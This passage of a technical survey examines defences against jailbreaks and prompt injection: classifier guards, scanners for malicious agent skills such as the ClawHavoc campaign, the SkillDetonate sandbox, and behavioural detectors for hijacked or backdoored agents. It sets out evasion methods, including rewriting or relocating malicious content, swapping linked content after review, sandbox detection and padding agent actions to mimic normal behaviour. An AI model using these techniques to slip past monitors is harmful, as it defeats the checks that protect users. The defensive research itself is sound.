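Cunningham and colleagues attributed part of the remaining weakness to the two classifiers working separately. An answer can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't see the question, because the answer's meaning can depend on it. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the input. To save compute, they put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it, which checks all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

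In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers the guarded model itself computes while producing an answer. At each token it calculates

p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ contains the model's internal activations, W and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already computed ψ. It also reduces the difference in reading ability, since it starts from the guarded model's own representation of the text.

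The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. On attacks from earlier red-team tests, the errors of the probe and the larger classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination worked better than either alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

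| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the reduction is only about a third compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older system.

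The evidence for the improvement in robustness comes from a small number of vulnerabilities. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7, so chance could explain part of the difference. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final system by January 2026. The paid programme had found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and considerable effort.

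These results apply to a narrower problem than prompt injection. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whoever asks for them, so the text contains most of the evidence. But the same instruction to forward a file may be an attack in one session and part of the user's request in another. Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with a fixed set of questions and left open how well the method would work in other settings.

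## Scanners for agent skills

An agent skill can carry an attack in its plain-language instructions, its code, or both, so a scanner has to check the whole skill before anyone installs it.

### How skills are distributed

A skill's main file contains a name, a short description and instructions. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent reads the description when a session starts and loads the instructions when a request matches the description. The agent then follows the instructions, and any scripts they call for run on the user's computer with the user's full privileges. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that was presented as a calculator but gave an attacker full access to the machine.

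Companies can choose skills for their staff, but anyone can get them from public registries. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries, which mostly gather links to public code repositories. Neither registry checks the skills centrally. Of the skills collected, 73,193 came from one of the two, SkillsMP. By June, SkillsMP listed more than 1.6 million skills, according to Guo and colleagues.

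Other marketplaces host the skills themselves, such as ClawHub for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The same article reports an audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills by the security company Koi, which found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 belonged to a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or YouTube summarisers, and had professional-looking documentation that listed another program as a prerequisite. On macOS this program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can buy for $500 to $1,000 a month, and on Windows it was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. The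 attackers wanted passwords saved in browsers, login keys for other computers, and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

Koc, Erichsen and colleagues report in *ClawHub Security Signals* that Koi later raised its count to 824 malicious skills as the marketplace grew. ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub automatically approves skills that seem harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones, and repeats the scan every day.

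A ClawHavoc skill is hard to judge from its files because the malware is stored elsewhere. The package may contain only an instruction to install something, and legitimate software often has prerequisites too. But the campaign was repetitive. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% used a fake prerequisite and 81% came from two accounts. A scanner that recognises this one pattern will do well on real malicious skills, even if it misses other kinds of attack. In their benchmark, VirusTotal's recall changed by as much as 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills they counted, which moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

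### How scanners judge a skill

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys nine scanners. Like the phrase filters for prompt injection, the simplest compare the skill's text and code with a list of patterns. Others parse the code and apply rules to its structure. One of these infers from the code what a skill can do and flags any ability beyond its declared permissions. A scanner can also get a verdict from a language model, as ClawGuard does. Five of the nine use only fixed rules, three combine rules with a language model, and one uses only a language model.

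A scanner can also use a classifier trained on labelled skills. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes one that scores the text of a skill's main file and sends high-scoring skills to a person for review. It doesn't cover malicious behaviour found only in the accompanying code, which the paper leaves to other kinds of analysis.

Rules that flag suspicious code also match a lot of legitimate software. A skill that reads an access key from the computer's settings may be stealing the key or using it to log in to a service. Liu and colleagues report that, in their data, no method without a sandbox had a precision above 1.1%.

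### How often three scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanner families on 67,453 ClawHub skills in a snapshot from 31 May 2026. VirusTotal checks the files with about seventy antivirus products and looks up the reputation of web addresses. A static analyser searches text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines rules with a language model to assess a skill's instructions and declared abilities.

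They measure the overlap between two scanners as

overlap = skills that both flagged / skills that at least one flagged.

| Scanners | Skills flagged by both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% |

Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the dataset, were flagged by all three scanners. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, and 81.9% of these were flagged by only one.

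The overlap with SkillSpector is low partly because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, nearly half the dataset, while static analysis flagged 4,434. SkillSpector flagged 79% of those 4,434 skills, but even if it had flagged all of them, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. Its developers intend its findings as advice about risk, so a warning often means that a skill has a lot of power, not that anyone is abusing it.

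VirusTotal and static analysis provide better evidence of disagreement because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434. Both flagged 586 of the same skills, not much more than the 343 or so expected by chance if their verdicts were unrelated.

A registry therefore can't solve the problem by simply combining the verdicts. If it blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would lose 52.8% of its skills, and if it blocked only those that all three flagged, it would block very few.

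It is harder to tell which scanner is right, because the dataset has no human verdicts. ClawHub's automated review, which mostly uses GPT-5.5, classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these. SkillSpector had flagged all 14 that it assessed and had no result for the other 192. Koc and colleagues infer from the difference in counts that the two scanners detect different risks, since VirusTotal examines code for malware and SkillSpector mainly assesses instructions. But the missing results alone could explain SkillSpector's lower count. The automated review also receives the scanners' results as input, so its verdicts aren't an independent check on them.

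### Two changes of form

These skills were unchanged from what their publishers had uploaded, so the disagreement mainly reflects gaps in what the scanners detect rather than attempts to evade them. Ji and colleagues tested evasion using 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub. The skills were identified through published lists of attackers' accounts, skill names and files. The simulated attacker can read the scanners' rules because all the scanners are open source.

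The researchers tested eight of the nine scanners. Their results don't include the one that relies on a language model alone. Cisco's scanner and Nova, which both combine a language model with rules, were expensive to run, so the researchers tested them on only a random sample of 100 skills.

Ji and colleagues tested two kinds of change to skills: rewriting the visible indicators that a scanner matches, and placing the malicious content where the scanner does not check. They measured how many originally flagged skills got past the scanner after a change.

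Moving the content worked on at least 96% of the skills for each of the six scanners tested on the full collection, and on more than 90% for Cisco's scanner and Nova. Rewriting worked on more than 80% for five of the six, 67.7% for the sixth, and 96% for Cisco's scanner. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* reports that in June 2026, malicious test skills also passed ClawHub's scanning, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by the marketplace skills.sh.

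Rewriting reduced the number of problems Nova reported by 46%, compared with 81% to 98% for the other seven scanners. Nova matches text by meaning as well as by keywords, so this result fits the idea that learned representations are less sensitive to wording. But moving the content still reduced Nova's findings by 97%, because a learned representation can't help if the scanner never receives the content.

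### Did the altered skills still work?

Ji and colleagues required every altered skill to keep the text the attack depended on, such as the address that would receive stolen data. They also tested whether the changes affected what skills can do, using SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which an agent needs several skills to succeed.

| Agent | Original skills | Rewritten | Content moved |
|---|---|---|---|
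| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 52.6% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 51.7% | 62.0% | 55.9% |

The figures are the share of tasks completed. They rose slightly in every case, but with no statistically detectable difference. This shows that the changes leave ordinary skills usable. It is less direct evidence about malicious skills, because the tasks measure useful work and not whether an attack succeeds. The sandbox results below are more convincing on that point, because most of the altered malicious skills that Ji and colleagues ran there still produced harmful effects.

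### How SkillDetonate works

SkillDetonate is a defence that runs a skill in a sandbox and judges it by what it does. An attack that steals a password has to read the password and send it somewhere, however the instructions are written or packaged. The defence is meant to use that effect as a conserved feature.

Liu and colleagues had already used a sandbox to look for malicious skills. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers that held fake passwords and keys. In 762 cases they saw suspicious behavior, such as a connection to an undocumented address, but after reviewing the code and logs they confirmed only 157 skills as malicious. Legitimate skills also read files and connect to servers, so sandbox analysis has to distinguish theft from ordinary work.

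SkillDetonate tries to do this automatically by following sensitive data. It gives the skill to an ordinary agent in a container and records the agent's requests to the operating system, for example to read a file, start a program or open a network connection. A layer between the agent and the file system controls what each read returns:

- If the file belongs to the skill, the agent gets its real content.
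- If the file is on a list of sensitive files, such as login keys, the agent gets a unique marker instead of the secret.
- For any other file, the system reports that it does not exist.

The markers let SkillDetonate follow data through the agent. The agent never receives the real secret, so if its output contains the marker, that part of the output must have come from the sensitive file. Ordinary computer monitoring can't show this because it doesn't record how a language model uses what it reads.

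If a program compresses or encrypts the data, the marker is no longer visible, so SkillDetonate also records which programs and files have been in contact with marked data. A program becomes marked when it reads a marked file, and every file it writes afterwards becomes marked too.

Suppose a skill for tidying up expense reports makes the agent open a login key. The agent receives a marker. A script compresses the file that contains it, and another program uploads the result:

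login key → script → compressed file → upload program → outside address.

Each step passes the mark on, so SkillDetonate can connect the upload to the key without decompressing anything, whatever compression method the script uses. But the rule is deliberately broad, so if the script also wrote a harmless log after reading the key, the log would be marked too, and sending it to an outside address could cause a false alarm.

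Some skills create new instructions while they run. When SkillDetonate detects a new instruction file among the skill's own files, it gives the file to the agent in the same session. The agent then carries out those instructions as if they had been in the package from the start.

The verdict depends on two rules. The confidentiality rule forbids marked data from reaching any outside address not on a trusted list. The integrity rule forbids the skill from writing outside permitted folders and from installing or running programs from untrusted sources. A ClawHavoc skill would break the integrity rule when the agent installed the fake prerequisite.

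These rules are also hand-designed features, because a person chooses the sensitive files, trusted addresses and permitted folders. Unlike a pattern scanner's rules, they describe what a skill does instead of how it looks, but an incomplete list still leaves a gap. If a skill tried to steal a file that nobody had listed, the sandbox would report that the file did not exist, and the skill would have nothing to send. On a user's computer, the same skill might find the file.

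### Results on real and synthetic attacks

Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with a language-model judge and with Cisco's scanner, this time using only the scanner's fixed rules. The judge used the same agent and model as SkillDetonate, but the researchers only asked it whether each skill was malicious. The real attacks came from Guo and colleagues' collection, and the harmless skills came from SkillJect, a synthetic benchmark.

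| | Cisco, fixed rules | Language-model judge | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real malicious skills caught, original | 98.6% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Same, rewritten | 10.1% | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Same, content moved | 9.6% | 56.6% | 90.5% |
| Average of the three | 39.4% | 73.4% | 87.3% |
| Harmless skills flagged, average | 11.3% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Time per skill | 21 seconds | 38 seconds | 153 seconds |

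Cisco's scanner did best on the original skills but missed about nine in ten after they were rewritten or their content was moved. The language-model judge lost fewer than five points when skills were rewritten but almost 28 when content was moved. But the researchers tuned the rewriting against Cisco's scanner, so the comparison exaggerates the language model's advantage. An attacker who tested drafts against the judge would probably get more of them past it.

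SkillDetonate's detection rate stayed between 83.8% and 90.5%. Both changes alter a skill's appearance, which has little influence on SkillDetonate's verdict. The study shows that SkillDetonate resists attacks designed for other scanners, but no one in the study tried to design an attack against SkillDetonate itself.

The paper reports two detection rates for SkillDetonate on the synthetic malicious skills in SkillJect. The abstract gives 97%, rounded from 96.7%, which is the average over original skills, rewritten skills and skills with moved content. The main results table gives 94.8% because it adds a fourth group, altered by other researchers' evasion method, of which SkillDetonate caught 89.3%. The 94.8% is the better summary of SkillDetonate's robustness because it includes an attack that its developers did not create.

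The 2% false-positive rate is based on only three false alarms in 150 harmless cases, including altered versions, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Cisco's scanner flagged 30% of the harmless skills whose content had been moved, and the language-model judge flagged 38%. SkillDetonate flagged none of them because unpacking a harmless skill produces no forbidden effect.

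Ji and colleagues also removed parts of SkillDetonate to see what each contributed. Without data marking, it caught 95.8% of the synthetic attacks, almost as many as the full version, but its false-positive rate rose to 16%. Without the step that passes new instructions to the agent, it caught only 30% of the attacks with moved content.

### False alarms and cost at a marketplace

Precision again depends on how rare attacks are. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills, of which 157 were confirmed as malicious. At its measured rates, SkillDetonate would catch about 137 of those attacks and flag about 1,960 harmless skills, for a precision of 6.5%. In Koi's audit of ClawHub, 12% of the skills were malicious, so precision there would be about 86%. A registry could reasonably use SkillDetonate to block skills automatically during a campaign like ClawHavoc, but would otherwise need people to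 review what it flags.

Testing time is less of an obstacle. Guo and colleagues report that major platforms receive more than 500 new skills a day. At 153 seconds per skill, one sandbox could test 500 in about 21 hours. It would need about four months to test all 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset, but a registry could run many sandboxes at once. Ji and colleagues suggest keeping static scanners as a quick first check and running skills in a sandbox before trusting them.

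### Attacks that the sandbox missed

In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no effect to detect. In other cases the skill needed something that was unavailable in the sandbox, such as an account, an access key or a server that was no longer running. A few skills took longer than the 15-minute limit.

The test also left out 81 of the 703 real malicious skills because their effects could not be reproduced in a single Linux sandbox. Ji and colleagues describe the reasons as technical and consider their recall a lower bound. Calling it a lower bound seems too generous, because a registry has to judge those skills too. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its average recall would have been about 77% instead of 87.3%. Better sandboxes could make some of these skills testable, for example by imitating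 other operating systems.

When the agent testing a skill refuses a malicious instruction, the skill appears harmless, even though another user's agent might follow the same instruction. Ji and colleagues propose training an agent to follow every instruction in the sandbox, including those a normal agent would refuse. They also expect attackers to write skills that behave differently when they detect a sandbox, as some malware already does. They say that no test of this kind is guaranteed to reveal everything a skill might do.

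### Can an attacker disguise the effects?

Ji and colleagues argue that a malicious skill can hide its appearance but still has to produce effects. This is true of a successful attack, but the detector can use those effects only if they occur where and when it can observe them.

Some attacks never reach the operating system. A skill can make an agent give biased answers or reveal its confidential instructions, and the only trace may be the agent's reply. SkillDetonate's rules cover files, programs and network connections, so they would miss such an attack even if it worked in the sandbox. Guo and colleagues had the same difficulty when checking whether their generated attacks worked. They could confirm most code-based attacks from records of system activity, but for attacks made only of instructions they had to rely on the agent's replies, usually with a language model as judge. They confirmed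 94.5% of the code-based attacks and 75.8% of the instruction-only ones.

Other effects occur only after the test. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that in June 2026 the security firm AIR published a harmless-looking skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. The skill linked to outside content, which AIR replaced after the checks. A sandbox test during the checks would have loaded the harmless content and correctly reported no harmful effect. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, emphasises this gap between review and use, and notes that AIR sells security products.

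Criminals have used delayed changes too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh that Zenity Labs uncovered. The attackers copied existing skills, waited until the copies had many installations, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though this figure includes repeated installations by the same users.

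A registry can catch this kind of change by testing every new version. Users can also compare the files with the version that passed and refuse to run anything different, although this would stop skills from updating themselves. Neither measure helps if only the content behind a link changes. The sandbox would then have to repeat its test regularly, and an attacker could still change the content between tests.

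SkillDetonate also can't run as is during normal use, because it replaces secrets with markers, and a skill that needs a real key to log in to a service would stop working. A version for everyday use would have to pass on the real key and still track where it went, which is harder once the language model has read the key.

Finally, harm may come from a combination of skills rather than from any one of them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, found that skills which scanners passed individually about 98% of the time could cause harm when an agent used them together. They point out that a safe combination must have safe parts, but safe parts can still form an unsafe combination. SkillDetonate runs only one skill at a time. Testing every pair of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset, about 2.3 billion pairs, would take some 11,000 years of sandbox time at 153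 seconds each. It would be more practical to test only the skills that a user has installed together, or to monitor the agent's behaviour while it uses them.

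## Detectors built on designed features of an agent's behaviour

A guardrail that monitors a running agent can record the agent's tool calls, which are evidence that a text filter or a skill scanner lacks. An attacker can phrase a planted instruction in countless ways, but a hijacked agent can usually steal a file or move money only by calling a tool. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) found that, across 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, the ten tools that most often returned planted instructions all read something, such as a web page or an inbox, while the ten that hijacked agents called most often all changed or sent something.

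Agents also send messages and change files in normal use, so a single tool call is rarely enough to tell whether an agent has been hijacked. Developers of behavioural detectors therefore compute features across several steps of a session.

### Features borrowed from fraud detection

Fraud departments usually judge a payment or login together with other signs, such as a burst of activity or a device the customer hasn't used before. Yu and colleagues built their detector on the same principle. It uses two thresholds to decide whether to allow, restrict or block each tool call.

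The detector uses 42 features: 11 for the current prompt, 8 for the session so far, 6 for the proposed tool, 6 for outside content and sensitive resources, and 11 "trajectory" features for patterns across turns. It turns them into a score with 180 boosted decision trees, each making at most four comparisons in a row. The EMBER malware detector uses the same kind of model.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's price list, and the supplier's web page contains a planted instruction with no listed keyword. The agent fetches the page, summarises it, opens a confidential contract and then proposes to mail the contract to an unknown address. Let fetching and summarising each have a risk of 1, and reading a confidential file or sending mail a risk of 3. Some of the features would then be:

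| Feature | Turn 1: fetch page | Turn 2: summarise | Turn 3: read contract | Turn 4: send mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious keywords | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative tool risk | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| High-risk share of the last three turns | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| File not seen in normal use | no | no | yes | no |
| Recipient not seen in normal use | no | no | no | yes |
| Turns from sensitive read to outside send | none | none | none | 1 |

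If the trees gave scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the thresholds were 0.4 and 0.8, the system might ask the user for confirmation at turn 3 and would block the mail at turn 4. Rewording the planted instruction would not change these numbers unless it added a listed keyword.

Changing the agent's behaviour works better for the attacker. If the agent fetched two more harmless pages before sending the mail, the high-risk share at sending would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and the gap between reading and sending would grow from one turn to three. The recipient would still be new. Cumulative risk would rise to 10, but a long harmless session can reach that too.

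### Results on synthetic sessions

Yu and colleagues found no public benchmark with labelled multi-turn sessions, so they generated 12,000 sessions from templates. The attacks belong to four families. In the first, the agent reads a sensitive file and mails it out. In the second, it makes some harmless page visits first. In the third, it moves gradually from low-risk to high-risk tools. In the fourth, it makes several sensitive reads in quick succession before a single send.

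The test set contained 1,200 harmless sessions and 1,200 attacks. The researchers scored each session at several points, which gave about 6,000 partial sessions, and counted a partial session as an attack if the full session ended in an unsafe action.

| Detector | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Attacks stopped | Time per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
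| Language model, current turn | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Language model, last three turns | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| 42 designed features | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The detector built on designed features stopped 92% of attacks even though its recall was only 0.66, because one alarm before the harmful action is enough to stop an attack. Many of the misses are probably early turns, when an attack may not yet differ from ordinary work. The detector was more than nine times as fast as the language-model baselines, even though it ran on a single processor thread and they ran on a graphics card.

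The comparison is weaker evidence about designed and learned features than it appears from the table. The baselines used a four-billion-parameter language model only to turn text into numbers, which a simple classifier then scored. The single-turn baseline received only the prompt and any outside content, while the designed features also covered the proposed tool and the session's history. Its threshold was also set very high, with no false alarms in the rounded figures. Its AUROC of 0.85 implies that a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. Yu and colleagues correctly argue that an encoder restricted to one turn cannot recover evidence spread over several, but the low recall is also partly a result of the threshold.

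They then trained the detector on each group of features alone, and on all the features except one group.

| Feature group | Alone: F1 | Alone: attacks stopped | Left out: F1 | Left out: attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.57 | 62% | 0.75 | 87% |
| Session | 0.74 | 86% | 0.65 | 86% |
| Tool | 0.00 | 0% | 0.77 | 95% |
| Context | 0.27 | 33% | 0.82 | 97% |
| Trajectory | 0.76 | 87% | 0.68 | 76% |

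With all 42 features, the detector had an F1 of 0.81 in this experiment and stopped 94% of attacks. The trajectory features alone did almost as well, and removing them let the most attacks through. Yu and colleagues write that removing any other group made little or no difference, but removing the session features lowered F1 to 0.65, a larger drop than removing the trajectory features caused. Both groups summarise several turns, so the broader conclusion that cross-turn features contribute most to detection still holds. Small differences between rows mean little, because the full detector's F1 was 0.76 in the main comparison and 0.81 here.

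The bigger problem is that the features were designed around the attacks used to test them. The high-risk share of the last three turns was designed to capture rapid sensitive reads, cumulative risk to capture gradual escalation, and the gap between reading and sending to capture two-step theft. Training and test sessions also came from the same templates. The experiment therefore shows that the trees can recognise four known patterns from features made for them. Leaving one attack family out of the training data would have better tested how the detector handles an unfamiliar attack.

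Nobody tried to evade the detector either. Yu and colleagues name the static feature set as a limitation and suggest updating it as attacks change. They also propose studying whether learned representations of a session would improve performance and robustness.

Precision would also be much lower in ordinary use. If attacks made up about half of the partial sessions in the test but only one in 100 in practice, precision would fall from 90% to about 8%.

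### The same features on a different language model

Behavioural features can stop working even when no attacker changes anything. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) presents a detector for agents with a backdoor, a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger activates. Of the detector's 51 features, 12 describe the agent's actions, 15 their sequence, 14 the flow of data and 10 the timing.

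Sanna collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six language models. Half of the traces came from agents with a backdoor. Some backdoors came from malicious examples in the agent's context that made it collect and disclose files when a request contained certain words. Others came from tampered tools that copied data elsewhere before returning a normal result.

Sanna trained a random forest on 160 traces from each of six language models and tested each forest on held-out traces from all six. Accuracy averaged 92.7% when the training and test traces came from the same model, and 49.2% when they came from different models. Half of the traces had a backdoor, so guessing would have given 50%. The highest accuracy for any pair of different models was 54.0%.

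Timing features varied most between models. Five of the ten differed strongly, compared with none of the 15 sequence features. A detector may therefore have learned one model's normal timing and misread another's. Sanna notes that each model ran on its provider's hardware, so some of the differences may come from servers and networks. If so, an agent's developer could cause a similar failure just by changing the hosting company.

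Sanna found that the stable sequence features alone didn't separate the two classes well enough. For some stable features, such as the number of data dependencies between steps, the measured variation across models was exactly zero. These features may have had the same value in almost every trace, in which case they can't help to identify a backdoor.

Training on all six models together raised accuracy to 89.8%, and adding the model's identity as a 52nd feature raised it to 90.6%. Nearly all the improvement came from the broader training data, although Sanna emphasises the identity feature. Combining the six separate detectors by majority vote gave an accuracy of 62.8%, because most of them were wrong about any given model.

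These figures are probably optimistic. Sanna kept a backdoor trace only if at least two features differed from the harmless average by more than one standard deviation, so the test excluded backdoors that barely changed the features. Even so, Sanna calculates that if 100 of 10,000 daily sessions contained a backdoor, the detector would miss about 7 of them and flag about 703 harmless sessions.

### What six features find in AgentDrift

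AgentDrift contains attacks that weren't written to match a particular set of features. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had a language model generate sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They labelled all 71,024 steps, so researchers can check whether a detector finds the step where an attack began as well as whether it flags the session.

The collection has 4,000 ordinary sessions, 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 sessions in which the agent refused an injection, and 1,500 hard negatives. The attacks follow three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent takes one or two harmful steps and then returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, the agent continues the task and takes a single harmful step later.

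As a baseline, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a logistic regression on six features:

- the number of steps
- the number of outside recipients
- whether there was any outside recipient
- whether there was any outside web address
- the number of calls to tools whose names suggest an action, such as "send" or "delete"
- the number of different suspicious terms, from a list of 26

A recipient counts as outside if the address and its domain belong to neither the user nor the user's contacts. The baseline flagged the following shares of the test sessions:

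| Type of session | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Full hijack | 88.0% |
| Delayed hijack | 23.1% |
| Partial hijack | 8.2% |
| Attack that the agent refused | 18.7% |
| Hard negative | 11.6% |
| Ordinary session | 10.5% |

It caught 55.4% of attacks overall, with an AUROC of 0.734. Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that nearly half of the attacks can be found only by modelling the sequence of steps, because a few harmful steps are hard to detect among many normal ones.

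A simpler explanation, which their own figures support, is that the baseline mostly checked for an outside recipient. Outside recipients occur in 53.7% of attacks, 10.0% of ordinary sessions and 9.9% of hard negatives, close to the share that the baseline flagged in each case, and the two recipient features had the largest weights. Such a check gives the same result whether one step has an outside recipient or five do. The baseline probably missed most partial hijacks because they contained no outside recipient, so another feature might catch them without any information about order. On the same collection, the simple detector of Abbasi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.879.

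The suspicious terms were a poor indicator of successful attacks, appearing in 71.0% of them but in 94.7% of refused attacks and 97.3% of hard negatives. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to check the labels, it made a similar mistake, rejecting 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because their legitimate content looked suspicious. The researchers therefore checked the structure of all the labels with a program and read 1,200 sessions themselves.

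### Who controls each feature

A detector's accuracy on existing attacks doesn't show how easily an attacker could change the features it uses. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish between features that an attacker sets and those the attacker only influences. A third useful group is features that an attack must have to cause the harm.

| Control | Examples | What it takes to change the feature |
|---|---|---|
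| Set by the attacker | keywords in a fetched page, length of the returned text | rewriting the planted text |
| Influenced by the attacker | number, order and spacing of calls, length of the session | getting the agent to act differently |
| Required by the harm | reading a secret, sending it to an outsider, deleting a file | giving up the attack or finding another route to the same effect |

Features set by the attacker can be useful against careless attackers, but an attacker who knows about them can change them directly. One example is the length of returned text, which Abbasi and colleagues tested separately. An attacker can influence the agent's behaviour less reliably, because the agent may ignore the extra instructions or carry them out badly. A longer detour by the agent also gives the user more time to notice.

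The features that a harm requires are the behavioural counterpart of the conserved features in PDF malware, and they depend on the type of harm. Theft needs a route out, but an attack that deletes files doesn't need a recipient. In AgentDrift, 32.7% of attacks had neither an outside recipient nor an outside web address, and 20.4% had no suspicious term either. A detector would need a separate feature for each kind of harm.

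An attacker's control over these features also depends on what they have access to. Someone who plants text in a web page can influence the timing of an agent's steps only indirectly, while someone who tampers with a tool can set its response time and the size of its output. Sanna concedes that an attacker who knew the 51 features could adjust a backdoor's timing and tool use to resemble normal behaviour, but assumes that nobody does.

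The trajectory group in the ablation by Yu and colleagues mixes features that an attacker can influence, such as the gap between reading and sending, with features that theft usually requires, such as a new recipient. The results for the whole group therefore don't show which of these the detector relied on. The padded version of the invented session would probably still trigger an alarm if the detector relied on recipients, but it might pass if the detector relied on the gap and on bursts of activity.

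### Mimicry of normal behaviour

Attackers of older systems could also make harmful behaviour look normal. Around 2000, researchers built intrusion detectors that recorded a program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. A typical detector stored every run of six consecutive calls it saw in normal use and later treated unfamiliar runs as suspicious. These runs were designed features of behaviour, much like the order of an agent's tool calls.

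Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave a precise condition for evading such a detector. Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists if and only if some sequence belongs to both:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅.

For these detectors, a computer can describe both sets exactly and search for a member they share. In experiments, the search took less than a second.

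Wagner and Soto tested the method on the pH detector, trained on two days of normal file transfers from a server. Their first search found no way to disguise an existing attack, because three of its steps never occurred in the server's normal behaviour. They then realised that an attacker could cause similar harm without those steps. When they revised the attack, the search found a sequence that produced no mismatches. They didn't run the attack, but they confirmed the result with separate detection software. A defender who had searched only for variants of the original attack would have wrongly concluded that the server was safe.

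Attacks were easy to disguise because the detector recorded which calls a program made but not their arguments or results. It could not distinguish calls that had an effect from calls that did nothing, so an attacker could pad an attack with ineffective calls, as spammers pad messages with innocent words. A detector that records only the names of the tools an agent calls has the same weakness.

Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, replied that researchers worried too much about mimicry. Somayaji had helped develop pH, so he was defending his own line of work, but the reply makes some good points. Another group's detector, which examined the arguments of calls, had caught Wagner and Soto's attack because the padding used very odd arguments. However, a detector that examines such detail needs more training to learn what is normal, and it raises more false alarms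 until it does.

Other developers avoided false alarms by deriving a program's permitted behaviour from its code instead of from observing the program run. Their detectors resisted many mimicry attacks but missed any attack that used the program's own legitimate functions. Inoue and Somayaji point out that most of the attacks in the original research on system calls worked this way, and that only one could reasonably have been disguised by mimicry. This weakness applies strongly to agents, because a hijacked agent does its harm with tools it is allowed to use. Inoue and Somayaji recommend combining several simple profiles of different kinds of behaviour, each tuned to raise few false alarms, even if each misses some attacks.

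Some detectors also use information about a program's internal state. In *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues accepted that this information makes evasion harder, but questioned how much it limits an attacker and presented a new way to evade such detectors. *Extended Abstract* (2018) describes a learned model that follows the branches a program takes between calls. In preliminary experiments, its developers could distinguish many ineffective calls from real ones, and they expect mimicry to be considerably harder against it.

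### Mimicry against learned models of behaviour

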